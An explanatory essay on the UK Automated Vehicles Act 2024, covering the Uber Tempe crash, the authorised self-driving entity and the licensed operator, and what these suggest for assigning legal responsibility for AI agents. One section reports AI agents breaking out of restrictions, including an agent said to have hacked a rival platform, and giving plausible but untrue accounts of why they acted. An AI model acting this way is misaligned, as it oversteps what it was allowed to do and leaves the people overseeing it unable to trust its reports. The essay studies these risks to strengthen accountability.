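# Legal Entities Answerable for AI Agents When No Human User Is in Charge

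## Why the law needs someone to answer when no human is in charge

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps towards it and carries them out through other systems, for instance by sending messages, placing orders or moving money. A self-driving vehicle does something similar on a road. Either can hurt someone through an act that no person chose. A court can hardly fine or imprison software, so lawmakers have to decide which person or company is legally responsible. The UK Parliament did this for vehicles in Great Britain in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, much of which is not yet in force. Under the Act, one company will be responsible for how a driverless vehicle drives, and a second, licensed company will oversee its journeys. Whether a similar arrangement could work for AI agents depends partly on what it means for a person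 to be in charge of a machine.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency.

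The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account of the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians.

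With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an imminent collision. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, then brake at full strength only if that would avoid the crash. Uber left it to the safety driver to reduce the severity of a crash that had become unavoidable. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

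The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of safety drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with drugs in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These are not legal findings, because the NTSB does not assign fault.

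Prosecutors considered Uber's criminal liability first. The county prosecutor's office had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign, so it passed the file to another county to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Polk (2019), the second county's attorney, wrote in a letter dated 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Neither she nor her office gave reasons, so nobody outside the office knows why Uber was not charged. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. She returned the rest of the case and advised having an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

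Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence was a felony that could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article for the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

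Of all the people whose choices shaped those 5.6 seconds, only Vasquez was convicted. That is hard to call plainly unjust, because the investigators thought an attentive safety driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But she was easy to identify because she was in the driver's seat, where no one sits once a company removes the safety driver.

### What road law loses with the driver

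The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, spent more than three years on this problem at the British government's request. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), supplied most of the ideas in the 2024 Act.

Most legal duties on the road fall on a human driver. Many concern the driving itself, such as keeping a lookout, staying under the speed limit and stopping at red lights. Others include insuring the car, keeping it roadworthy, making sure children wear seat belts and reporting accidents. A separate body of rules covers how manufacturers design and build vehicles. The United Nations makes the same division, with one working party for vehicle standards and another for road traffic. An automated driving system belongs in both categories, because it is a piece of equipment that also determines how the car behaves. If regulators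 approved it only as equipment, it would be allowed to drive without a driving test, and the police would have nobody to charge if the car ran a red light.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected the obvious solution for self-driving cars, which is to keep a person in the seat and still call that person the driver. Their main reason was what consultees called the "problem of passivity". Research shows that people find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and that they react badly to a sudden hazard once their minds have wandered. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose six levels of driving automation are the industry's standard terms, expects a person in a level 3 car to notice a burst tyre and pull over. The Commissions thought this was too much to expect. Even drivers with both hands on the wheel tend to panic and brake when a tyre bursts, and 612 people died in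 incidents involving burst tyres in the United States in 2019.

They also worried that a list of events the human must respond to may turn out to be a list of things the software cannot handle. Such duties "could be used to blame human users for failures within the ADS" (the automated driving system). They framed this worry generally, but it reads like a comment on the Tempe case.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission therefore wanted a clear rule under which anyone the law requires to pay attention is the driver, and anyone else cannot be punished for failing to notice things. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), their analysis of the consultation responses, reports that 50 of the 84 people and organisations who answered agreed with the proposed test and six opposed it outright, while many of the rest had reservations. The Motorcycle Action Group put the contrary view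 that a driver with a duty to oversee operations is the responsible operator.

When a vehicle has no driver, someone else must take on the driver's duties. The Commissions recommended three "legal actors" to share them: a company that vouches for the vehicle and answers for how it drives, a "user-in-charge" in the driving seat where the vehicle needs one, and a licensed organisation that oversees the journey where it does not. They identified each job a driver does and looked for somebody able to do it.

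### What the statute means by "autonomous" and "in charge"

Parliament adopted this structure in May 2024. The definitions below have not yet been applied, so there is no practice to show how regulators or courts will interpret them. Under the statute, ministers cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and licensing operators requires further regulations.

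Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, and no individual, is controlling it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". "Control" means control of the vehicle's motion. "Equipment" includes software and electronics outside the vehicle that interact with it, so a car steered by a computer in a distant building would still qualify.

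The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission advised against using the word "autonomous" in legislation. Philosophers use it for beings that act on their own values, which cars do not have, and the word may hide how much an empty car relies on people in a remote control room. The UK Parliament used the word anyway, but defined it entirely by what humans, nearby or remote, are doing.

Uber's car would not have counted as autonomous, however much of the driving the software did, because Uber had put Vasquez there to monitor and intervene, which section 1(5) rules out. The car would also have failed the "self-driving test" in section 1(2), even if it could be called autonomous whenever she looked at her phone, as in the last seconds, and nobody was monitoring. A vehicle passes that test only if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally, and a system that relies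 on a person to brake cannot. The Act would therefore not have helped Vasquez, because its immunity covers people in authorised vehicles and she was a safety driver in an unauthorised test car.

That immunity belongs to the user-in-charge. Section 46 defines this as an individual in an authorised vehicle who has a user-in-charge feature engaged and is in position to control the vehicle "but is not controlling it". Despite the name, the user-in-charge is not in charge of the driving. Under section 47 they commit no offence arising from how the vehicle drives, subject to exceptions, while section 49 treats them as a driver for everything else. If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set time, the immunity generally ends when that time runs out, even if the person has not taken control.

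Section 12(2) deals with vehicles that have a feature authorised for use without a user-in-charge. A trip by one of them is a "no-user-in-charge journey" if, at any moment, the feature is engaged or nobody inside is controlling the vehicle. Because either condition is enough, the licensed operator's duties still apply if the feature cuts out while the car is empty, when neither the software nor a person is driving. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road with nobody in control or in position to take control, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

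### AI agents and the chain of companies behind them

A car's software moves one object along roads, where a regulator can test it beforehand, but AI agents' activities have no such natural boundary. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that rules for physical systems such as vehicles are specific to one activity, "so that general conclusions are hard to draw". This is a fair reason not to copy the Act wholesale. However, their analysis identifies the same gap, the lack of a person to answer when no human is in charge.

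Reed and colleagues say that only the human user has "goal autonomy", the power to decide what to aim at, but that the user gives the agent "solution autonomy", the power to decide how to get there. If a manager tells an agent to cut the firm's shipping costs, the agent may change carriers, cancel a contract or bring in other agents to negotiate, none of which the manager has chosen. Reed and colleagues warn that the agent may recruit an untrustworthy helper, put the firm's aims above its customers' interests, or break out of restrictions that block its goal. As an example of the last risk, they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

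Reed and colleagues think that AI agents are less predictable than people. This is a reason against treating an agent as another employee, even though employers already answer for staff who choose their own methods. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may also be much more or less willing to take risks than the firm that uses it, without anyone at the firm noticing. If asked afterwards why it acted, it will give a plausible explanation that may not be true.

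Most agents are built and run by a chain of organisations. A developer trains the AI model. An integrator, or several in succession, may then adapt the model into a product for a particular use. An operator, such as a bank, runs the product in its business. The person affected, perhaps a customer whose account the agent has frozen, had no part in building or running it.

Knowledge is unevenly divided along this chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it. Integrators fit the model to the setting where the harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The operator understands its own business best but may know nothing of flaws further up the chain, because suppliers keep them confidential, have not noticed them, or could not have noticed them until the parts ran together. Reed and colleagues borrow from the legal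 scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor the idea that accountability requires the same party to have both knowledge and control. Because no one party has both here, Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on any one of them makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control. They would keep the operator mainly responsible and have the others share responsibility according to what each contributed.

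Car-making has long supply chains too, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission would have let the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two take responsibility for a vehicle, so long as one of them registered and had been closely involved in assessing its safety. This seems to partly answer the worry that knowledge is scattered across firms, because a company that must answer for the whole vehicle has a strong reason to find out what its suppliers know, and can refuse the role if they will not tell it.

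### Who counts as being in charge of an AI agent

The vehicle definitions provide a rough test for whether someone is in charge of an AI agent. The equivalent of "control of motion" is choosing and carrying out the agent's individual steps, and the equivalent of monitoring is watching those steps closely enough to stop the next one. The test is hard to apply in four situations, each for a different reason.

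A person who only sets an agent's goal is like a passenger who types in a destination. Neither controls what happens along the way, so the person is not in charge of the agent's steps. They may still be answerable for their own mistakes, such as giving the agent an unlawful goal or access to accounts it should never have had. Similarly, under section 48 of the Act, a user-in-charge has no immunity if the vehicle enters a toll road and nobody pays. The comparison weakens as the goal gets vaguer, because a destination leaves a car only a handful of routes, while a goal like "Double our sales" lets an agent do almost anything. At some point, choosing so loose a goal looks careless in itself.

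For Reed and colleagues, the legal position is the same even if a user approves every step without reading it. A human still makes the final decision, at least in theory, and the firm has to prevent rubber-stamping through training and procedures. Vasquez was in much the same position as that user, with a duty to watch a machine that usually needed no watching. The 2024 Act is more careful about when someone whose attention was elsewhere becomes responsible. Under it, ministers must set requirements designed to make the transition demand perceptible and to give the person enough time to prepare and take control. An approval button that appears two hundred times an hour allows 18 seconds a step and doesn't show which steps matter. But letting the approver off altogether would be a mistake, because nobody would then have a reason to read anything. It seems better to hold the approver responsible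 for what a careful person could have caught in the time, and the organisation responsible for the design of the approval queue.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission first suggested that a vehicle could count as self-driving even while someone in a control room monitored it on a screen. They changed their position after a significant minority of consultees found it odd that monitoring from inside the vehicle would disqualify it but monitoring from outside would not. Their final position distinguishes monitoring from being receptive to an alert, since a person who hears a fire alarm has not necessarily been watching it. Staff who monitor a vehicle in order to intervene are driving it remotely, while staff who respond to a request are only assisting. They may, for example, identify a strange object or agree that the car can mount the pavement at low speed to let an ambulance pass,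 provided that the vehicle's own system still judges whether the path is safe.

An assistant who tells the car that a bag of concrete is an empty plastic bag can cause harm, but is still not in charge. For AI agents, the proviso will often determine whether a human is in charge. If an agent asks a clerk whether an invoice looks genuine and checks the answer against other evidence, the clerk is an adviser. But if the agent simply pays whatever the clerk approves, the clerk has made the decision.

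One person supervising hundreds of agents cannot be monitoring them in the statutory sense. If 300 agents each take one step a minute, the supervisor has a fifth of a second per step. The supervisor can only respond to alerts, so the agents remain autonomous and the supervisor's role is roughly that of a worker in a remote operations centre. The Commissions found little information on how many vehicles one such worker can handle. Vehicles may go for hours without needing help, but a flash flood or a protest on a motorway could make many of them need it at once, so an operator needs enough staff for the peak. Failures may cluster even more among agents that share an underlying model, because a flaw in the model affects all of them.

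The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission chose to regulate the organisation that runs the control room, because safety there may depend less on any one worker's skill than on connections, screens and staffing levels, which the employer pays for. They recommended no new criminal offence for individual assistants, because overworked or under-equipped staff could end up being blamed for their employer's failings.

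## The authorised self-driving entity, which answers for how the car drives

The UK's 2024 Act gives the central part of a driver's job to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which will have general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. No company holds the role yet, and the statement of safety principles that has to come first is still a draft.

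### From the self-driving test to the public register

A vehicle needs two permissions. Type approval covers it as a piece of equipment and largely follows international technical standards. Authorisation covers how it drives, and starts with the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act. Under that test, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, meaning anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The result can vary with place and conditions, so a shuttle might pass on one quiet route and fail in a city centre.

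The company will have to prove that its vehicle passes. In *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024), a set of policy notes, the previous government expected the company to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The nuclear, oil and rail industries already use safety cases. According to the Department for Transport's *Summary of Responses and Next Steps* (2026), some respondents to a government call for evidence in 2025 objected that regulators would rely too heavily on the manufacturer's own material. They compared this unfavourably with driving tests and the regulation of medicines. Their worry is reasonable, although the comparison with medicines is not very strong, because drug companies run their own trials too. Ministers could address the worry by using their power under section 11 to make rules on examining vehicles.

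Ministers can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. Under section 4, they must identify the feature that does the driving and specify whether it needs a user-in-charge, how it is engaged and disengaged, and the places and circumstances in which it passes the test, known as its authorised domain. One car can have several features. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission gave the example of a car that drives itself on motorways with a user-in-charge and parks itself in some car parks without one.

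Section 7 of the Act covers features that hand control back to a person through a transition demand. The car must keep driving safely while it waits and cope safely if nobody takes over. The Act sets no minimum waiting time. An existing United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires at least ten seconds, but a newer draft leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure, as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains.

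Under section 6, ministers must write requirements designed to ensure that each authorised vehicle has a designated entity "at all times". Section 10 requires a public register that names the entity for each authorisation. An authorisation takes effect only when ministers enter it in the register, so the public will be able to find out which company answers for a vehicle before anything goes wrong.

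### How safe the car has to be

Section 2 sets two aims for the statement of safety principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

The Department for Transport published its draft in June 2026, in *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation*. Under the ten draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

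1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control of its movements at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave in ways that other road users can predict;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
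8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Under the tenth principle, a company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data that represent similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A good record in Arizona would not be enough by itself.

The Act allows ministers to demand more than the careful and competent standard, but the draft sets the level at "equivalent", the lowest the Act permits. The Department for Transport argues that this is still above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It also wants to match the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses almost the same words, and expects a tougher standard to delay vehicles that could save lives. To show the possible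 benefit, it cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi operator, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department concedes that this is one company's record in another country. The comparison also seems to be with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers.

Opinion on the standard has been divided for years. When the previous government proposed it in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses, including seven from vehicle makers or technology developers, 11 from safety and road-user groups and none from academic bodies. Some respondents thought the standard too low, because it implied accepting today's road deaths and because a machine doesn't get distracted. They also doubted that the public would accept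 a machine no safer than a good driver. Others thought it a realistic balance and warned that a higher standard would mean more checks, higher costs and slower deployment. The Department for Transport did not count how many took each side. Respondents agreed more on fairness. Of those who answered, 85% wanted a principle on equality, and the sixth draft principle partly reflects this.

The larger problem may be that nobody has defined a careful and competent driver. The draft describes behaviour instead of setting a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The department's reasons are that early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and that collision figures are only available once the cars are on the road. Ministers would therefore authorise a vehicle based on how it behaves in tests and trials, before they know how many people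 it hurts. They must publish a report on the whole fleet's performance each year.

This seems hard to avoid for the first vehicles, but it leaves the standard open to interpretation. The Dutch vehicle authority interprets "careful and competent" strictly, as describing a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had insisted that any standard must be measurable. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology industry body ITS UK, supported the draft but similarly asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

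The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. By early December the government did not appear to have published its response or put a final statement before Parliament.

### What the company must be able to do

Under section 6, ministers' requirements must aim to ensure that the entity is of good repute, of good financial standing and capable of doing its job competently. The detailed rules do not exist yet. The Department for Transport set out its early thinking in a call for evidence that closed in March 2026 and had not published a formal response by late July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

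Good repute is already used as a test in bus and lorry licensing. Unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences would disqualify a company, and the department might also look at the company's senior staff and disciplinary history. The company might show competence by submitting a documented safety management system that states who is responsible for what.

The department wants the entity to have enough money to update the vehicle's software throughout its life, respond to the regulator's demands and pay any penalties. It might accept an overdraft or an insurance policy in place of cash reserves, which would help smaller firms enter the market. But an overdraft is weak evidence that the money will be there, because a bank can often withdraw it just when the company gets into trouble, and an insurance policy can cover bills without ensuring that anyone updates the software.

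After authorisation, the entity must still ensure that the vehicle "continues to satisfy" the self-driving test, even though a software update can change how thousands of cars behave overnight. The Act has no specific rule on when an update is large enough to need a fresh authorisation, and the department has asked for views. Requiring one for every update would delay urgent safety fixes, but never requiring one would let a company replace the system that regulators had tested. Some owners may also fail to install an update, leaving a fleet running several versions of the software. Those vehicles could become hard to treat as one type, because an authorisation for a type has to fit every vehicle of that type equally well.

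A car that hasn't changed can also stop passing the test, for example because a council redesigns a junction or a new kind of vehicle becomes common. The entity would have to notice and respond, perhaps by updating the software or asking ministers to narrow the authorised domain.

### Losing the authorisation

Under section 8, ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation whenever the entity agrees. Without its agreement, they generally have to be satisfied that someone has failed to meet an authorisation requirement, that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or that it no longer passes the self-driving test throughout its authorised domain. If they only suspect one of these and plan to investigate, they can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation in the meantime. Schedule 1 adds a further case and sets out the procedure, including rights of appeal.

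Section 8 has no threshold of seriousness, so ministers can withdraw a car's authorisation after a single infraction, such as an illegal turn, whereas a person with one speeding conviction usually keeps their licence. This is hard to reconcile with the self-driving test, which a vehicle can pass with an "acceptably low risk" of infractions. Ministers may authorise a car knowing that it will occasionally break a rule, and then gain the power to withdraw the authorisation the first time it does.

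The best argument for such a low trigger is that if one car misreads a new road sign, others with the same software probably will too, so a minor infraction can be the first sign of a serious fault. Ministers also don't have to use the power, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the regulator to concentrate on understanding what had happened and improving safety. Fines and other penalties are also available, which should make ministers less likely to withdraw authorisation over small errors. But until there is a record of how ministers use the power, a company considering a large investment has to trust their restraint and the appeal process.

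Ministers can take the milder step of varying the authorisation. If a car drives well on dry motorways but fails to detect lane markings in heavy rain, they can remove heavy rain from its authorised domain. The varied authorisation must be one they could have granted in the first place.

A change to a vehicle's authorisation normally takes effect as soon as ministers notify the entity, but the person sitting in the car may not know about it. A suspended vehicle no longer counts as authorised for the user-in-charge's immunity, so someone reading a book in the driving seat could in principle become responsible for driving they were not watching. Ministers must therefore impose requirements designed to stop people from using a vehicle without knowing that its authorisation has changed. The 2024 policy notes explain that the immunity continues if the entity fails to tell a user who could not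 reasonably have known about the change.

### Who may call a car self-driving

A person who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Department for Transport also argued that overselling driver-assistance systems damages trust in them and in genuine self-driving vehicles. *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that section 78 of the Act lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, but that the offence of using those words for other vehicles had no effect until ministers chose them. They set out the words in regulations that they put before Parliament in July 2026.

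From 7 January 2027, businesses may not use eight terms when marketing a vehicle to users in Great Britain unless ministers have authorised the vehicle or listed it as self-driving under a 2018 Act. The terms are "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself", "drive autonomously", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "automated" and "automated driving". Simmons & Simmons note that a company may still use "autonomous" or "automated" to describe a single feature, as in "autonomous emergency braking", if this does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

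The offence applies to businesses anywhere in the world and carries up to two years in prison. Directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or it happened through their neglect. A business has a defence if it aimed the words only at users outside Britain and took all reasonable precautions to keep users in Britain from seeing them or to make clear that the words were not meant for those users.

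An advertisement can mislead without using any reserved words, for example by showing a driver with folded arms. Under section 79, a business also commits an offence if its marketing is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In July 2026, Simmons & Simmons still listed the commencement of Part 4 of the Act, which contains both offences, as a future step.

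Companies have other reasons to choose modest names. In November 2026 Tesla renamed its "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the change to Tesla's attempt to win European and British approval. The old name would have been a problem in Britain from January anyway, because it contains a reserved term.

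The marketing rules give the entity another reason to keep its authorisation. A vehicle whose authorisation is suspended stops counting as authorised under sections 78 and 79, so a company that kept advertising it as self-driving could commit an offence.

### Who takes the role, and what happens if the company fails

Section 6 follows the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission in leaving open whether the entity should be the company that builds the car or the one that writes its software. Each may prefer the other to take the role. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, in *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles*, thought software developers might resist the role and that the carmaker was the more natural candidate. It also pointed out that the entity would need money for recalls. But a carmaker that buys its driving software from another company may be unable to examine or correct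 it.

Ministers don't have to settle this argument, because a vehicle can't be authorised until somebody accepts the role. If the two firms can't agree, neither earns anything from the car as a self-driving vehicle. They can divide the costs between themselves by contract, and the regulator still has one company to deal with. But the role could go to whoever has less bargaining power. A large carmaker might push it on to a small software firm or a subsidiary with few assets. The requirements on finances and competence are the main protection against this, and how well they work will depend on how strictly ministers write them.

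It is less clear what happens if the entity becomes insolvent or leaves the market. Cars often last for well over a decade, longer than many technology companies. Under section 6, ministers' requirements should ensure that an authorised vehicle has an entity "at all times", but sections 1 to 11 don't provide for a successor if the entity fails. Ministers could suspend or withdraw the authorisation of a vehicle that no longer had one. This would protect other road users but leave owners worse off. They could still drive a car with a steering wheel themselves, but they couldn't use a driverless taxi that has none.

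An entity could also stay solvent but stop supporting its older models. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence asked how regulators should assess companies whose older vehicles can no longer receive software updates. The Department for Transport has suggested that an entity should have funds for updates throughout a vehicle's life, which would help, provided the money is still there years later.

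Ministers could go further, because sections 5 and 6 let them set conditions for becoming and remaining an authorised self-driving entity. They could require each company to name a successor in advance, keep a fund that creditors can't touch, or deposit its code and safety case with a third party. A successor would still need engineers who understood the system, and would have to be willing to answer for another company's design. A buyer would probably accept those terms for a large and profitable fleet, but might not for a few hundred ageing cars.

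## The no-user-in-charge operator, which oversees the journey

Drivers are responsible for more than driving. When a car breaks down, its driver moves it out of the way and calls for help. Drivers also pull over when police officers signal them to, and find another route when a street is closed. The authorised self-driving entity answers for how the vehicle drives, but a vehicle that drives perfectly can still get a flat tyre. The law cannot leave these jobs to whoever is on board, because a driverless taxi may be carrying a child, someone who is drunk or someone who has never held a licence, and a delivery van may have no one on board.

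The UK's 2024 Act therefore provides for a second company, the "no-user-in-charge operator", to oversee journeys with nobody in position to drive. No company is licensed as an operator yet, because ministers have not made the regulations that would create the licence. The need for such a company is already visible in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes "disjointed interactions with emergency services". The committee also heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill.

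### What "overseen" means in law

Under section 12, ministers may make regulations that license operators, impose requirements on them and list them in a public register. This power is optional, whereas ministers must set requirements for the self-driving entity. But they have little choice about licensing operators if they want driverless vehicles, because the Act makes it an offence to run one without a licensed operator.

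If ministers do make the regulations, they must aim to give the operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. Like the entity, the operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Section 13 covers administration, including fees, renewals, appeals and the suspension or withdrawal of licences. It also lets ministers attach conditions to a single licence, so they could, for example, allow a new firm to run 20 vans in one town and require it to apply again before expanding.

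Ministers may give some of this work to the traffic commissioners, the independent regulators who license bus and lorry operators. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) compare a no-user-in-charge operator to a bus operator, which has to know where its vehicles are, maintain and insure them, and run them safely.

Under section 12(3) of the Act, an operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing requirements apply to it for that journey, whether or not anyone is watching. If the only worker in the control room falls asleep, the operator is still overseeing the journey in the legal sense, although it has probably broken the terms of its licence.

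If oversight meant constant watching, an overseen vehicle could hardly ever count as autonomous, and a journey would become illegal whenever a worker looked away from a screen. But the Act's protection is only as good as the regulations, since every journey would count as overseen even if the licence demanded very little. Germany relies less on the company and requires a human "technical supervisor".

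### What the operator would have to do

In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked 26 questions about operator licensing and made few firm proposals. It suggested that an operator might track each vehicle's location, planned journey, passengers and load. When something went wrong, the operator might send a support vehicle, talk to passengers or the emergency services, or help the driving system remotely. The department also asked how operators should prevent and respond to crimes inside a vehicle, such as sexual assault, when no staff are present.

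Like the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the department distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It thinks assistance tasks "should not be safety critical". That may be hard to achieve, because advice about whether to wait or go is harmless in a car park but could be safety critical on a level crossing. The department asked what training, health checks and working hours remote assistants should have, and how many vehicles each should support.

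In remote driving, a person in the control room steers and brakes. The department asked whether to allow this in three situations:

- moving a faulty vehicle to the side of the road at low speed;
- getting a vehicle past an obstacle that its system can't handle even with advice;
- routinely driving part of a trip, such as the local roads between a warehouse and the motorway.

The last of these would change the operator's job most, because the company would employ drivers every day. It would also move responsibility for the driving. Under section 44, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction only while its self-driving feature is engaged, so once a remote driver has taken over, ordinary driving offences would presumably apply to that person. The department worried about hacking, lost connections, video delays and how much a remote driver can see.

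Maintenance is less novel but may be just as important. Lorry drivers usually walk around the vehicle to look for defects before setting off, and *Driverless trucks and vans*, by the law firm Weightmans, asks what happens to that check when there is no driver. A haulier may also need both an ordinary goods vehicle operator's licence and the new one, and "operator" may mean something different in each. The department has asked which existing lorry rules it should drop or change for driverless ones.

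Some operators will want to contract out maintenance, data management or even the control room. The department expects these operators to remain legally responsible, and asked what restrictions to put on such contracts. Keeping responsibility with the operator seems right, since otherwise an operator could be little more than a shell company with a licence. A contractor that employs the remote staff will still know more than the operator about how tired or busy those staff are, so the operator would need a right to inspect the contractor.

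Owners of private cars would also need an operator if they wanted the car to drive home empty. The department suggests that the operator might deal with breakdowns while the owner stayed responsible for insurance and roadworthiness. In effect, the owner would have to subscribe to an oversight service, and would lose the driverless feature if the service closed and no other operator took on the car.

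The table shows how the tasks would be divided. Only the first two rows come from the Act itself.

| Task | Who would do it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally | Entity | Section 6 |
| Detecting and responding to problems on a journey | Operator | Section 12 |
| Updating the driving software | Entity | Call for evidence |
| Acting on advice from remote staff | Operator supplies the staff, but the vehicle's system makes the final driving decision | Call for evidence |
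| Maintaining and insuring the vehicle | Operator for a fleet, perhaps the owner for a private car | Call for evidence |
| Notifying the regulator of an incident | Operator | Call for evidence |

One company may hold both roles, and the department has promised an integrated scheme for firms that do. This would suit a business that writes its own driving software and runs its own taxis. It could not blame a separate developer or operator for a fault, and its control-room staff could report problems directly to its engineers. However, a separate operator has a commercial reason to complain about bad software, while a combined company may prefer to deal with it quietly. The regulator would therefore need to look more closely at what a combined company reports.

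### A van stops across a junction

Suppose a driverless van is delivering parcels at eight in the morning. Roadworks have narrowed a junction. The van enters on a green light, can't find a path it rates as safe, and stops across both lanes. It alerts the control room at once. The operator's procedures call for an answer within a minute, but seven other vans have stopped at the same time and nobody responds for 12 minutes. An ambulance has to turn back. A police officer waves the van forward, but it doesn't move.

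The entity is mainly responsible for explaining how the van came to stop there. Stopping in a yellow box, for example, could be a traffic infraction. When the regulator asks whether a human driver would have committed an offence, section 44 requires it to assume that nothing can be proved about that driver's state of mind. It can therefore consider only offences that depend solely on what the vehicle did. If roadworks were within the van's authorised domain, the entity has to explain why the software couldn't handle them. Stopping is often the right response to uncertainty, as the entity might argue, but a careful driver would have waited until there was room on the far side.

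The 12-minute delay is mainly the operator's failure, because the alert arrived and nobody acted on it. The operator might say that it couldn't have foreseen eight stops at once, and blame a faulty software update that affected the whole fleet. If the update was at fault, the entity shares responsibility for the rush of alerts, but a competent operator would still have enough staff for such a peak.

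Responsibility for missing a police officer's signal is harder to assign. Under section 57, an officer can direct a self-driving vehicle by any communication that its equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to". Ignoring such a direction can be an infraction. A car with a user-in-charge can avoid the infraction by issuing a transition demand and passing on the officer's message, but there is no one in an empty van to receive either. If the van should have recognised a hand signal, the fault lies with the entity. If its designers meant such directions to go through the control room, the operator's delay may be the cause.

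The operator would bear most of the blame if it had let mud build up on the sensors or had sent the van outside its authorised domain. The entity would bear more of it if the van had never raised an alert, although an operator with a duty to detect problems should notice that a van hasn't moved for 12 minutes.

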